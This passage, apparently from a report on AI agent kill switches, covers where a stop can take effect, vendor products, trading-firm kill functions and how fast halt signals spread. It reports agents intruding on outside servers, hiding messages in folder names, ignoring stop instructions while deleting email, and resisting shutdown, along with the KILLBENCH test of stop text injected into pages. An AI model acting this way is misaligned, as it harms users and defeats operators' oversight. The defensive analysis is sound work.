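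The same boundary applies to copies of a model. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be capable of a "full shutdown". Perez notes that the definition covered a model's training, the model itself and the derivatives that the developer controlled. It did not cover copies under someone else's control. This limit is realistic, since a developer cannot switch off a computer it does not run, but a full shutdown under the bill could still have left copies running.

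Reid and colleagues distinguish between marketplaces whose members accept common rules and the open internet, where nobody has authority over all the agents. Members of a marketplace can agree in advance on a joint response to an incident, but a firm on the open internet may be unable to find out whom to ask. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents. If an agent copied itself onto computers outside its owner's control, no organisation could enforce a shutdown everywhere.

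Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI, a customer, asked the next day whether the incident affected its data. It did not yet suspect its own agents. OpenAI discovered the connection on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. By then the agents had run their own programs on Hugging Face's servers, which OpenAI did not control. Only a record of the agents' actual connections, not a list of approved outside parties, could have revealed this contact.

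Unintended connections are the hardest to record, because designers list the links they build. A harmless example occurred in 2025 in the AI Village, a long-running experiment in which agents share files and a group chat. According to Reid and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a plausible name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, even though people repeatedly told them it was not real. Shutting down o3 would have left the file in place, and an inventory of agents and their messages would not have shown that the file connected them.

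Reid and colleagues suggest mapping how information actually flows between agents, which could reveal such links before an emergency. But the map will miss any link that the firm's monitoring doesn't record. OpenAI's agents wrote the messages on their second board into folder names, so a map that recorded only which agents used the repository would not have shown that they were exchanging messages. A firm that cannot rule out such links has reason to halt everything that shares a storage system or credential with the faulty agent, including agents that its records show as unrelated.

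## Choosing where the stop takes effect

A firm that cannot list all its agents can still halt them if everything they do has to pass through a point the firm controls. Suppose the supplier in the example network accepts orders only from the firm's gateway. If the firm closes the gateway, even an unknown agent can no longer buy anything. With this approach, the firm has to find every route out of its network instead of every agent in it, and there are often fewer routes.

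### Seven places to stop an agent

Perez lists six places where someone can halt a running agent: the model, the connections to its tools, the server that runs its program, the servers that run the model, the processors they run on, and the power supply. The table combines the model and its servers in one row, and the processors and power supply in another. It also adds the agent's instructions, credentials and network connections.

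| Enforcement point | What stops | What may carry on | Who usually controls it | What else it disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions | Whatever the agent agrees to stop | Everything, if the agent misses or ignores the message | The user | Little |
| The program that runs the agent | The agent's next steps | Tool actions under way, helper agents, a copy restarted elsewhere | The firm using the agent, or its cloud provider | Healthy agents on the same server, if the whole server goes down |
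| The gateway to its tools | Requests that pass through the gateway | The agent itself, and actions by other routes | The firm using the agent | Healthy agents that need the same tool |
| Its credentials | New requests that need the password or key | Requests already accepted, and tokens that have not expired | The firm or service that issued them | Everyone who shares the credential |
| The model service | New decisions | Instructions already issued, and code that needs no model | The model's provider, or whoever runs the connection to it | Every agent on the same account or model |
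| The network | Traffic to and from the blocked addresses | Work inside the machine | The firm, its cloud provider or an internet provider | Other traffic on the same connection |
| Hardware or power | All computing on the machine | Copies on other machines, and effects outside | The data centre, utility or chip maker | Everything on the machine, possibly including its logs |

The example firm rents its servers from a cloud company and uses a model that another company runs, so it can operate only some of these controls itself. It needs help with the rest and may not get it quickly. Perez describes how antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain Conficker, a computer worm that spread from 2008. One participant said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". The law does little to ensure that a firm gets such help.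 Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found none that provides for halting a system at several sites at once.

How much disruption a stop causes depends on how precisely it can single out one agent from others. Feldgoise and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), group stops into levels, from hardware and physical infrastructure up to software and communications. Each level has narrow and broad versions. For example, a network operator can block one address or cut the connections between many, and a data centre operator can disconnect a single chip or the whole building.

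In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could cut off access to the models but could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both from everyone. According to Perez, it restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July.

Feldgoise and colleagues advise looking for the least disruptive stop that will end the incident. If someone is misusing a commercial model, blocking an account or an internet address may be enough. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader stops and involve more organisations. This approach depends on knowing the source of the incident, which responders often do not know at first. In that case, they may be right to start with a broad stop and narrow it once they find the source.

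The receiving system can also be an enforcement point. In July 2026 Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by OpenAI's agents without knowing whose agents they were. It did not need an inventory or access to OpenAI's controls. But such a stop protects only the system that imposes it, and the agents can carry on elsewhere. Perez also suggests adding the agents' communication channel to his list, because OpenAI's agents coordinated through a software repository they were only supposed to read.

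Chips are the least developed option. Axios describes a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that run only with valid authorisation. Someone could halt a system by declining to renew its authorisation, even if no signal could reach it. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they need strengthening against determined attempts to bypass them. Countries would also have to agree to build the mechanism into all the most advanced chips. Such a stop would be far too broad for a firm with a faulty purchasing agent.

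### Asking the agent to stop

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and control through chat messages. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta, asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act without her approval. The agent began deleting emails anyway. Yue sent messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it continued, and she had to run to the computer to stop it there. She explained on X that her inbox was so large that the software had compressed its record of the conversation and lost her original instruction.

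Both Yue's original instruction and her later messages were text for the model to read. A rule in the program, such as one that refuses every deletion until the owner confirms it on a separate screen, would have worked whether or not the model remembered the instruction. Perez argues that an instruction, however firmly someone words it, is only one more consideration for a model to weigh. Some models have also resisted shutdown in tests.

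An agent can also obey too readily. Perez cites a case in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner, and the agent followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and transfer its administrative privileges. A system that accepts stop commands therefore has to check who sent them and whether the sender has the authority to stop it. Perez recommends keeping both the check and the means of stopping outside the agent's control.

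Unlike cutting off access, a message may let the agent finish or reverse a half-completed step. A firm can therefore send the message first and cut off access a few seconds later if the agent has not stopped. The firm should shorten or skip the wait when the agent is acting fast.

### Stopping an agent through what it reads

A website owner cannot shut down a visitor's agent or revoke its access to a model, but can put text on a page telling the agent to stop. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) built a test called KILLBENCH to measure how well this works. They gave web-browsing agents 550 harmful requests, including collecting personal data and scanning a site for weaknesses, and placed a stop message on the second page each agent visited.

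The researchers tried four kinds of message. The first three were a direct command to halt, a legal notice citing computer-misuse laws, and a string of characters that a program had optimised to make a different model refuse. They found the fourth, called AutoGuard, through an automated search for text that would lead a model to conclude that its task was illegitimate.

Some agents refused the harmful request before reaching the message, and counting those refusals would have credited the message with stops it did not cause. Lee and colleagues therefore calculated:

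halt rate = runs that stopped on first reading the message ÷ runs not already refused

If agents refuse 20 of 100 requests at the start and stop work on 40 more after reading the message, the halt rate is 40 ÷ 80, or 50 percent. The table gives each method's average across 13 combinations of model and set-up. The last column shows how many harmless tasks agents running on GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, still completed when the same text was present.

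| Message | Average halt rate | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% |
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Direct command | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal notice | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Optimised string | 3.7% | 48.4% |

Results varied widely between models. AutoGuard stopped 98 percent of runs by one agent that used Grok-4.3 and could see images of the pages. Averaged across all four messages, the share of runs stopped was 46 percent for GPT-5.2 and 9 percent for Google's Gemma 4. When the attacker gave the agent standing instructions to ignore such messages, the share of all Grok-4.3 runs that AutoGuard stopped fell from 71 to 31 percent. The legal notice stopped almost no runs by a model stripped of its safety training.

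The effective messages also stopped most legitimate agents. That might be acceptable in a brief emergency, but a site that displayed them permanently would turn away useful visitors. Lee and colleagues suggest placing them only where misuse would do most harm, such as on payment pages. This would reduce the disruption, but the messages would be no better at distinguishing harmful tasks from harmless ones.

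Real halt rates could be lower, because the test ensured that the message reached every agent that had not already refused. If only half of the agents on a real website read the message, an average rate of 47 percent would fall to about 24 percent. Lee and colleagues ran each combination once, tested only web agents, and measured whether agents stopped but not how much harm this prevented.

Even the best result is too low for a network. If each of the example firm's 40 workers independently had a 98 percent chance of stopping, the chance that all 40 stopped would be less than even. At the 47 percent average, about 21 would carry on. Text on a page can help a website owner who has no other control over a visiting agent, but a firm that runs its own agents has better options.

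### What the current products control

NVIDIA (2026) compares agents with web pages in *NVIDIA Open Agent Safety Platform*. The company argues that browsing became safe because browsers stopped trusting the code in web pages and isolated each page from the rest of the computer, not because web developers promised to behave well. The comparison supports placing controls outside the agent. It is less helpful for deciding what those controls should block, since an unwanted purchase order can look just like a wanted one.

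MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells Agent Kill Switch, which works through the proxies that carry agents' requests to their models. An operator can stop a single request, a session, one running copy of an agent or a customer's whole account. MuleSoft says a quarantined agent cannot reach a model through any of the proxies and that neighbouring agents will refuse its requests. It also says that "Restore" returns the agent to its exact state before the stop, and that the system keeps a tamper-evident record of who intervened.

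MuleSoft told Axios that its kill order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That could be true of everything that passes through its proxies, but the company does not say how it would block a worker's program that has its own password for the supplier's website and has already received an order to place. Restoring the agent to an earlier state also does not undo what has happened outside it, so an order that the restored agent treats as pending may already have arrived.

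CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, launched its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026. Subin (2026), in *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can stop internal agents*, reported for CNBC that security teams could use it to stop a firm's own agents, prevent them from restarting and cut their access to the firm's network. The company told CNBC that the switch leaves the agent's code in place and uses connected gateways to cut the agent off from its models. A person has to make the decision to cut off an agent or reinstate it.

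The version sold at launch appears to have been narrower than that description. According to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026), it could block access to models through a gateway, but CrowdStrike was still developing controls for individual computers, cloud systems, identities, applications and browsers. CrowdStrike (2026) likewise describes the switch as a way to quickly control access to models and a foundation for wider containment. Some of the broader claims may refer to Falcon Guardian, the platform that includes the switch. CrowdStrike says the platform lists running and dormant agents on Windows and macOS computers and can block unauthorised agents on the computers a firm manages.

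NVIDIA's Sentry runs on a server's second processor, BlueField-4, while the agents run on the main processor (*Inside NVIDIA Sentry*, NVIDIA, 2026). Software that took over the main processor would therefore not gain control of Sentry. BlueField-4 sits on the server's only path to the model, and Sentry examines the traffic between agent and model. It also inspects the agent's working memory for signs of tampering or misbehaviour. NVIDIA says Sentry can contain an agent within milliseconds.

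That figure describes the speed of enforcement, which is seldom the slowest step. OpenAI's first action against the runs in July 2026 came more than five hours after an alert. Sentry would shorten such a delay only if it recognised the problem itself or if someone had authorised it to act without waiting for a person. It also cannot protect machines that lack the hardware, such as the home computer on which Yue ran her agent.

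All three products can cut an agent off from its model. This is practical because agents use many different tools, but nearly all agents need a model to decide what to do next. The stop is incomplete when instructions have already gone out, or when the agent can use another model the product does not control.

### What each cut does to the example network

To compare the options, suppose that the 5 seconds needed to complete an order consist of:

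- 1 second for the model to write the order;
- 1 second for the worker's program to check it and send it through the gateway;
- 3 seconds for the supplier's agent to confirm it.

With four orders starting every second, there are 4 orders at the model, 4 in the workers' programs and 12 at the supplier at any moment. The table shows what happens if the firm cuts one point and does nothing else.

| Only this is cut | Orders that still go through | Value | What remains |
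|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 320 | €160,000 | All 40 workers, which stop placing orders when the queue is empty |
| Model service | 16 | €8,000 | The workers' programs and 300 queued tasks |
| Order gateway | 12 | €6,000 | All 41 agents, with their other tools |

Cutting the orchestrator does not stop the 300 queued tasks or the 20 orders already in progress. Cutting the model service stops the 4 orders that the model is still writing, but the other 16 go through. Closing the gateway stops the 4 that the model is still writing and the 4 in the workers' programs. The remaining 12 have already reached the supplier, and only the supplier can cancel them.

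Cutting off the model service lets through just 4 more orders than closing the gateway, and the workers place that many in one second. If an engineer can cut off the model in 5 seconds but needs 20 to find the gateway's control, cutting off the model first prevents more unwanted orders. The engineer can then close the gateway.

These low totals also depend on how the firm built its programs. If the workers handle outages by switching automatically to another company's model, they will soon be placing four orders a second again. If they keep retrying, they will resume when the service returns and place the 300 queued orders. The firm therefore has to pause the queue before it restores access to the model.

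Closing the gateway blocks every order but doesn't stop the agents, which would go on taking tasks from the queue. A program that discards refused orders does no further damage, but one that saves them for later will send them when the gateway reopens. The agents may still be able to email the supplier or change the firm's stock records, since neither action passes through the gateway.

### Relying on one gateway

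A gateway gives the firm one place to apply the halt and check that it worked. If the gateway refuses the workers' orders, it does not matter which regions they run in, what software they use, or whether that software cancels actions cleanly. The gateway can also block purchases while letting agents check prices or cancel earlier orders, which they could not do if the firm cut off the model. Stockbrokers use similar gateways to check orders before they reach a market.

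This works only if the gateway is the sole route to the supplier. Perez points out that when an operator cuts off one tool, an agent's program may retry, substitute another tool or send the task through a different channel. An agent whose task is to buy goods may treat switching to another purchasing tool as an ordinary solution when one fails, without trying to defeat the halt.

Suppose one of the 40 workers can log in to the supplier's website directly. After the gateway closes, that worker still places six orders a minute, worth €3,000 in total. This is only a fortieth of the network's normal rate, but the gateway's log shows no orders, so staff may believe that the halt has succeeded.

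The firm can close such routes by keeping the supplier's password only in the gateway and by blocking the workers' other network connections to the supplier. It can also ask the supplier to reject orders that don't come from the gateway. After a halt, staff should compare the gateway's log with the supplier's list of orders, because only the supplier's list would include an order that bypassed the gateway.

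Relying on one gateway makes its failure serious. If it breaks down, either all purchasing stops or orders go out unchecked, depending on how the firm designed it. It is also a target for attackers. Perez describes Triton, malware that investigators found in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. Its makers built it to reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state, and it was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down. Someone who controlled the example firm's gateway could likewise let orders through while reporting them as blocked. Agents should therefore have no account that can change the gateway's settings.

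The firm could reduce its dependence on one gateway by installing several, as NVIDIA's design does by putting a control on each server. A breakdown at one gateway would then affect fewer agents, but the halt signal would have to reach every gateway. If the firm had one in each region and the signal reached only one of them, the 20 workers in the other region would keep placing two orders, worth €1,000, every second.

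## How trading firms and exchanges cut off orders

Share trading has several layers of control that can stop an order. A trading firm's systems check each order before sending it. The firm, its broker and the exchange can each cancel the order afterwards, and many exchanges cancel a firm's orders automatically when its connection drops. The table lists these layers, starting with the one closest to the trader.

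| Layer | What it can stop | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Limits checked before an order leaves | An order that is too large, badly priced or over a total | An unwanted order that stays within every limit |
| The firm's kill function | The firm's orders still waiting at exchanges | Completed trades, and new orders from a program that is still running |
| The broker's controls | Orders a client sends through that broker | Orders the client sends through another broker |
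| The exchange's kill function | A member's waiting orders on that exchange | The member's orders on other exchanges |
| Cancellation on disconnection | Waiting orders that the firm can no longer manage | Orders from a faulty program whose connection still works |

### Limits checked before an order leaves

The main American requirement is Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) says it applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or a similar system, including those that let customers use their access. The text of the rule, the SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*, requires a broker's controls to block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit for a customer or the broker itself, and to reject orders that have an unreasonable price or size or appear to be duplicates. FINRA's *Market Access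 Rule*, a guide from the brokers' self-regulatory body, explains that brokers test these controls periodically and that the chief executive relies on the tests to certify the controls each year. The rule does not require a kill switch for withdrawing orders already sent.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), a trading firm should check orders before it submits them, run real-time alerts for disorderly trading or breached limits, and control its market and credit risks after the trades.

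A limit only compares an order with a number, so it cannot stop an unwanted order of ordinary size and price. It can also block one of two orders that were meant to offset each other. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety of banks, gives an example in its *Final Notice* (2024) to Citigroup's London trading company. In May 2018 a client wanted to move about 3.5 million shares to Citigroup from another bank, which required Citigroup to buy and sell the same number at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each was worth more than €20 million. Staff split the purchase in two and sent an order for the first 2 million shares, but they did not notice until after the closing auction that the exchange had also rejected the sale. Without the sale to offset it, the purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price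 fell back the next morning.

### Cancelling orders that have already left

An unmatched order waits at the exchange until somebody accepts its price or the firm cancels it. A kill function cancels these waiting orders. Article 12 of the EU regulation, in *Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems*, requires a firm to be able to cancel any or all of them immediately, at any or all of the venues it uses. This includes orders from individual traders, trading desks and clients. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Otherwise, it could not cancel a faulty algorithm's orders without cancelling all the rest.

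CQG's *Emergency Controls*, a manual page for trading software, describes how an operator can cancel orders by customer, account, trader, contract or algorithm, and can limit the cancellation to buy orders or sell orders. The software then asks the operator to confirm, which takes a moment but could prevent someone from cancelling the wrong customer's orders.

In 2017, somebody asked the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) whether a firm had to link all its systems to a single button. ESMA answered in *Kill functionality* (2017) that the firm must be able to cancel any or all outstanding orders at any or all venues immediately. A firm that runs separate systems for shares and futures must therefore meet the same speed requirement as a firm with one system.

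Article 12 covers orders the firm has already submitted. Cancelling them does not stop the program that sent them, and some programs replace an order as soon as it disappears. The firm has to block new orders before it cancels old ones, for the same reason that an operator has to block new agents before ending existing ones.

The next layer is the broker. Some brokers let clients send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's own trading code. Because clients share this code, it is hard to block without cutting off all of them. Under the European Commission's regulation, such a broker's systems must let it monitor these orders and automatically block or cancel those that clients have no authority to send. To do this, the broker has to know who its clients are. In 2014 the American broker Wedbush Securities agreed to pay $2.44 million and admitted wrongdoing for giving market access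 to thousands of "essentially anonymous" overseas traders, according to The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015).

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires exchanges to have their own kill function. An exchange must cancel a member's waiting orders if the member asks it to because a technical problem prevents the member from deleting them. It must also cancel orders if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after the exchange or a regulator has suspended the member's trading rights. A firm whose own controls have failed can still get its orders withdrawn, but it has to contact every exchange that holds them.

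Cancellation on disconnection needs no request. The firm and the exchange regularly exchange short messages, called heartbeats, to show that the connection works. If the firm's heartbeats stop for a set time, the exchange assumes that the firm has lost control of its orders and cancels them. If that time is three seconds, the orders can still trade while the exchange waits, and a four-second network fault would cancel good orders. The larger problem is that a faulty program usually stays connected. Knight Capital's router could send orders throughout its 45-minute malfunction, so this safeguard would not have been triggered.

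### Goldman Sachs, 2013: staff lifted the automatic blocks

On 20 August 2013 Goldman Sachs sent about 16,000 mispriced orders to American options exchanges in less than an hour. An option is a contract that gives its holder the right to buy or sell shares at a set price. The SEC (2015) found that Goldman had just introduced software to match its own options orders with those of its clients. Goldman's orders were supposed to stay inside the firm until a client order matched them. A configuration error turned them into live orders, all priced at $1, and sent them to the exchanges before the market opened.

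Goldman had automatic blocks, which it called circuit breakers, that stopped outgoing options messages when the message rate passed a set level. The blocks worked, but an employee lifted several of them. SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule* reports that control staff did this repeatedly before the market opened and for two minutes afterward.

The employee worked in Mission Control, the unit that monitored the bank's trading systems. ThinkAdvisor's *Goldman Sachs Pays Fine for Roiling Options Market in 2013* (2015) reports that Goldman had switched to the new software the day before without telling the unit, and that the employee lifted the blocks without authorisation from the options traders. The Star adds that he believed he had the authority and that nobody objected. Someone unaware of the new software could easily have taken the blocks for a nuisance. The SEC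 found that Goldman had not properly circulated its policy on the blocks, and that the staff responsible for them did not fully understand the policy.

Tighter price limits could have stopped much of the damage earlier. Goldman applied much looser price checks before the opening, when waiting orders could build up before any of them traded, than during normal hours. The SEC found that limits similar to the normal ones would have caught thousands of the $1 orders.

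The National Law Review's *Bridging the Week* (2015) partly defends Goldman. It suggests that the bank probably had reasonable procedures that a few employees failed to follow, and warns that regulators can judge a procedure unreasonable just because it was imperfect. That is a fair caution about the configuration error, which one employee made without fully understanding the new order flow. It does not excuse the handling of the blocks, because the staff responsible had not received the policy on lifting them.

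The SEC also found weaknesses in how Goldman enforced its capital limit, though they played no part in the incident. Goldman calculated its usage only once every 30 minutes, left several business units out of the total for months, and had no automatic way to shut off orders when it passed the limit. It paid a $7 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

### Citigroup, 2022: hard blocks and warnings

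The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) gives a minute-by-minute account of a trading error at Citigroup in London on 2 May 2022. A trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system prepared orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

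The trader checked one field on the screen to confirm the total. A data feed was down, and the software had replaced the missing index price with –1, so the field showed minus 58 million, which looked close enough to the expected figure. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

Citigroup had hard blocks, which traders could not override, and soft blocks, which they could. The next table shows what happened to the orders at both kinds of block and then in CitiSmart, the system that executed them.

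| Control | What happened | Value of the orders |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks on single orders above $2 billion or 200 million shares | Cancelled 58 orders | $248 billion |
| Soft blocks, including one at $50 million for each order | Trader overrode them all together | $196 billion went on |
| Checks for missing data and closed markets | Refused 7 orders | $7 billion |
| Alerts for orders above $25 million | Warned staff 284 times but stopped nothing | $189 billion |
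| Automatic suspensions during trading | Suspended 242 orders | $163 billion |
| No further control | Left 42 orders free to trade | $24.6 billion |

The soft blocks appeared in one window as a list of 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA counted 65 hard blocks among them. The warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom of the list and did not show the value, because the same data feed was missing. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without reading the list, then "OK" in a second window that correctly showed about $196 billion.

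A hard block on the orders' total value would have cancelled everything. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion in 2022, but the bank had never introduced it in London. The limit on single orders was a poor substitute because 349 orders of up to $2 billion each could add up to almost $700 billion without breaching it.

CitiSmart began executing the orders at 08:56:40, using an algorithm that spread them over the rest of the day. This limited the damage more than any of the warnings did. By the time the trader cancelled the orders, CitiSmart had sold $1.4 billion of shares, less than one percent of the $189 billion it had received. Even these sales coincided with a fall of just over 4 percent in an index of European shares within five minutes.

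At 09:07 the trader looked at a different system, saw a large and growing negative position, and went back to find the mistake. The cancellation succeeded at 09:10:30, "after several attempts". About ten minutes passed before anyone noticed, and about three and a half more before the orders stopped. If CitiSmart had sold at a steady pace, it would have sold about $350 million of shares in those last three and a half minutes.

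The automatic suspensions stopped more than four-fifths of the orders that reached CitiSmart, but only after trading had begun. By 09:10:30 the exchanges had executed at least part of 283 of the 284 orders. One of these controls suspended an order when the share's price had moved by 15 percent since the order arrived. Staff had raised that threshold from 5 percent in March 2020 because markets were volatile early in the pandemic, and nobody reviewed it for the next two years. The FCA concluded that the old threshold would have suspended more orders.

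The team that normally watched CitiSmart's internal orders was on leave and had handed over to a desk that mainly served outside clients. That desk did not escalate the 284 alerts. It was answering clients' questions about the falling market, and it phoned other desks and searched the news for the cause. Another team's monitoring system filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

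The PRA also criticised Citigroup for testing its algorithms one system at a time and never following an order through all the systems, a test that could have exposed the gaps between their controls. In another part of the equities business, traders had changed a limit on order value 985 times in about a year without the required approval. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades and paid the two regulators about £61.6 million in penalties. Within two weeks it had added the $4 billion hard block in London, cut the limit on single orders to $250 million and restored the 5 percent setting.

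### What supervisors have found since

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten checked orders against adequate limits before the orders left the firm. Many enforced these limits on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit could not get past the firm's own gateway. Most firms also adjusted the limits to the type of algorithm and asset.

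The weaknesses were mostly about people. Some firms had not clearly recorded who was responsible for the controls, and at some, compliance staff did not fully understand how the controls worked. Most firms had a complete inventory of their algorithms, but a few inventories did not state who could operate each one. Some firms used other companies' algorithms without knowing enough about how they had been developed. Firms with these gaps could repeat what happened at Goldman, where the block worked but the person in charge of it did not know what it was for.

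The FCA based its findings on the firms' self-assessments and supporting documents, a data request and meetings. These are good evidence that the controls exist, but weaker evidence of how they would perform in an emergency. The FCA published no findings on how quickly firms could cancel their orders. It asked two firms for formal assurances that they would make progress, and by September 2025 had sent no further data requests, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

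European supervisors also examined firms' pre-trade controls together in 2024, as a follow-up to the 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets, according to Deloitte's *Mind the Gaps*. That crash coincided with Citigroup's orders. ESMA (2026) then issued a briefing on pre-trade controls, governance, testing and outsourcing, where national supervisors' practices had diverged, and on the use of AI in trading. When ESMA announced the briefing, it did not list kill functions among the areas of divergence. More than thirteen years after Knight Capital's failure, supervisors were still giving most of their attention to preventing bad orders, which is sensible because blocked orders don't have to be reversed.

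### Why a cancellation can come too late

A request to cancel an order has to travel to the exchange, and the order can trade while the request is on its way. Suppose messages take 5 milliseconds in each direction and a firm asks to cancel an offer of 1,000 shares. After 4 milliseconds, another investor's order reaches the exchange and buys 600 of them. The cancellation arrives a millisecond later and removes the remaining 400. News of the sale reaches the firm 9 milliseconds after it sent the request. Until then, the firm's records still show all 1,000 shares on offer.

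A faster connection makes it less likely that an order will execute before the cancellation request arrives, but cannot rule it out. The firm should treat the order as open until the exchange reports that the order was cancelled or executed. If the firm assumes the order is cancelled as soon as it sends the request, and the order executes anyway, its record of its position will be wrong, and it may place another unwanted order to correct it.

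Goldman appears to have cancelled too slowly to stop a large volume of mispriced orders from trading. According to SEC Actions, it stopped creating the orders before the market opened and began cancelling those it had sent, but some traded shortly after the opening. Those that traded covered about 1.5 million contracts on 150 million shares. Goldman had time to cancel before the opening because nothing could trade, but once the market opened, all the remaining orders could trade at once. A firm that cancelled 100 orders a second would need 160 seconds to withdraw 16,000.

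A cancellation that arrives in time still does not undo earlier trades. When Citigroup's trader cancelled the remaining orders, the bank had already sold $1.4 billion of shares and had to deal with the resulting position. A kill function can even make a position harder to reduce. If a firm has bought too many shares, cancelling everything would also withdraw any orders it has waiting to sell them. CQG's option to cancel only purchases or only sales lets the firm keep those orders.

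A firm can undo a completed trade only if the exchange agrees. Goldman could have lost $500 million but lost about $38 million, because the options exchanges cancelled many of the trades or adjusted their prices under rules on clearly erroneous trades. Two exchanges cancelled roughly 80 percent of the erroneous contracts traded on them, an unnamed source told Reuters (*Goldman losses from options glitch in tens of millions*, Better Markets, 2013). Knight Capital got much less relief, because the exchange cancelled trades in only six securities. A firm therefore cannot count on such rules when it estimates how much a late halt would cost.

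### What carries over to an agent's gateway

The limit on a total is the most useful feature to copy. In the example network, the orchestrator misreads a stock figure and the workers place ordinary orders of €500 at their ordinary rate. Limits on the size of each order or the number of orders per second would not block them. If the gateway also had a €60,000 budget for the product, the workers would use it up in 30 seconds, after 120 orders, and the gateway would refuse the rest. The gateway must count all 40 workers' orders together, since separate budgets could repeat Citigroup's mistake of limiting the parts but not the total.

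The gateway also has to update the total with every order. If it recalculated only every 30 minutes, as Goldman did with its capital, the workers could spend €3.6 million between two calculations.

A limit that only warns is even less effective with agents than with traders, because a program written to complete tasks may confirm and continue. The gateway should refuse the order or hold it until a person approves it. That person should see the total first, in a short message that does not depend on the data feed that may have caused the fault. If the total is missing, the gateway should refuse the order.

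Goldman's experience also suggests that staff should not lift a block before finding out what triggered it and checking with the people who run the agents concerned. The purchasing department should not be able to raise its own budget during an incident. Checking first delays useful purchases when the block is a false alarm. In the example, a ten-minute check would delay 2,400 orders, so a firm with many false alarms would soon be tempted to stop checking. It would do better to adjust the limits in quiet periods and give every temporary change an end date, which Citigroup did not do with its 15 percent setting.

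The gateway should label every order with the worker, task and model version, as Article 12 requires trading firms to do with algorithms and traders. An operator could then cancel the orders from one faulty task and leave the others alone. Cancellations should be exempt from any message limit. With a cap of four messages a second, the gateway would take 3 seconds to send cancellations for the 12 orders at the supplier, the same time the supplier needs to confirm them.

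The outer layers are harder to reproduce. An exchange handles cancellations in a standard way and reports the result for each order. European exchanges also have a legal duty to help a member that cannot cancel its own orders. A supplier's agent may have no cancel command. The example firm's contract would have to require one, along with a definite answer on whether each order was cancelled and a phone number for someone at the supplier who can refuse all the firm's orders when the gateway has failed.

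## How long a halt signal takes to arrive

A halt signal for a network of agents may have to reach dozens or thousands of enforcement points, whereas a firm can cancel a share order by sending one request to one exchange. Until the signal reaches the last enforcement point, some agents can still act. This propagation delay can be a tenth of a second or a minute, depending on how the operator distributes the signal.

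### Four ways to carry the signal

The operator's program can send the signal directly to every agent. If each message takes time s to send and time d to travel, the last of N agents receives the signal after N × s + d. With a sending time of 1 millisecond and a travel time of 50 milliseconds, the signal reaches all 40 of the example firm's workers in 0.09 seconds. Reaching 1,000 agents takes just over a second, because the last agent waits while the program contacts the other 999.

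In a tree, the program sends the halt signal to a few relays, each relay sends it to several agents, and those agents may send it to more. The delay depends mainly on the number of levels. If each sender contacts ten others, three levels are enough to reach 1,000 agents.

Agents can also spread the signal by gossip, in which every agent that has the signal passes it to another agent chosen at random in each round. The number of informed agents nearly doubles each round at first, but later most messages go to agents that already have the signal. *Randomized Rumor Spreading Revisited (Long Version)* (2023) proves that the expected number of rounds to reach all N agents is log₂ N + ln N, give or take a constant, and *Asymptotics for Pull on the Complete Graph* (2021) gives the constant as about 1.18. That is an average of about 10 rounds for 40 agents and about 18 for 1,000.

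Finally, the operator can change a shared flag, such as a setting in a database, that every agent reads at regular intervals. The table compares the four methods, assuming the times above, ten contacts for each relay, and agents that check the flag every 60 seconds.

| Method | Time until the last agent receives the signal | 40 workers | 1,000 agents | Messages | If one relay fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
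| Direct | N × s + d | 0.09 s | 1.05 s | N | There are no relays |
| Tree, with k contacts each | levels × (k × s + d) | 0.12 s | 0.18 s | N | Every agent below it misses the signal |
| Gossip | about (log₂ N + ln N + 1.2) × (s + d) | 0.5 s | 0.9 s | On the order of N log N | Other agents usually deliver the signal |
| Shared flag | up to the checking interval | 60 s | 60 s | N per interval, all the time | There are no relays, but no agent learns of the halt if the flag's server is down |

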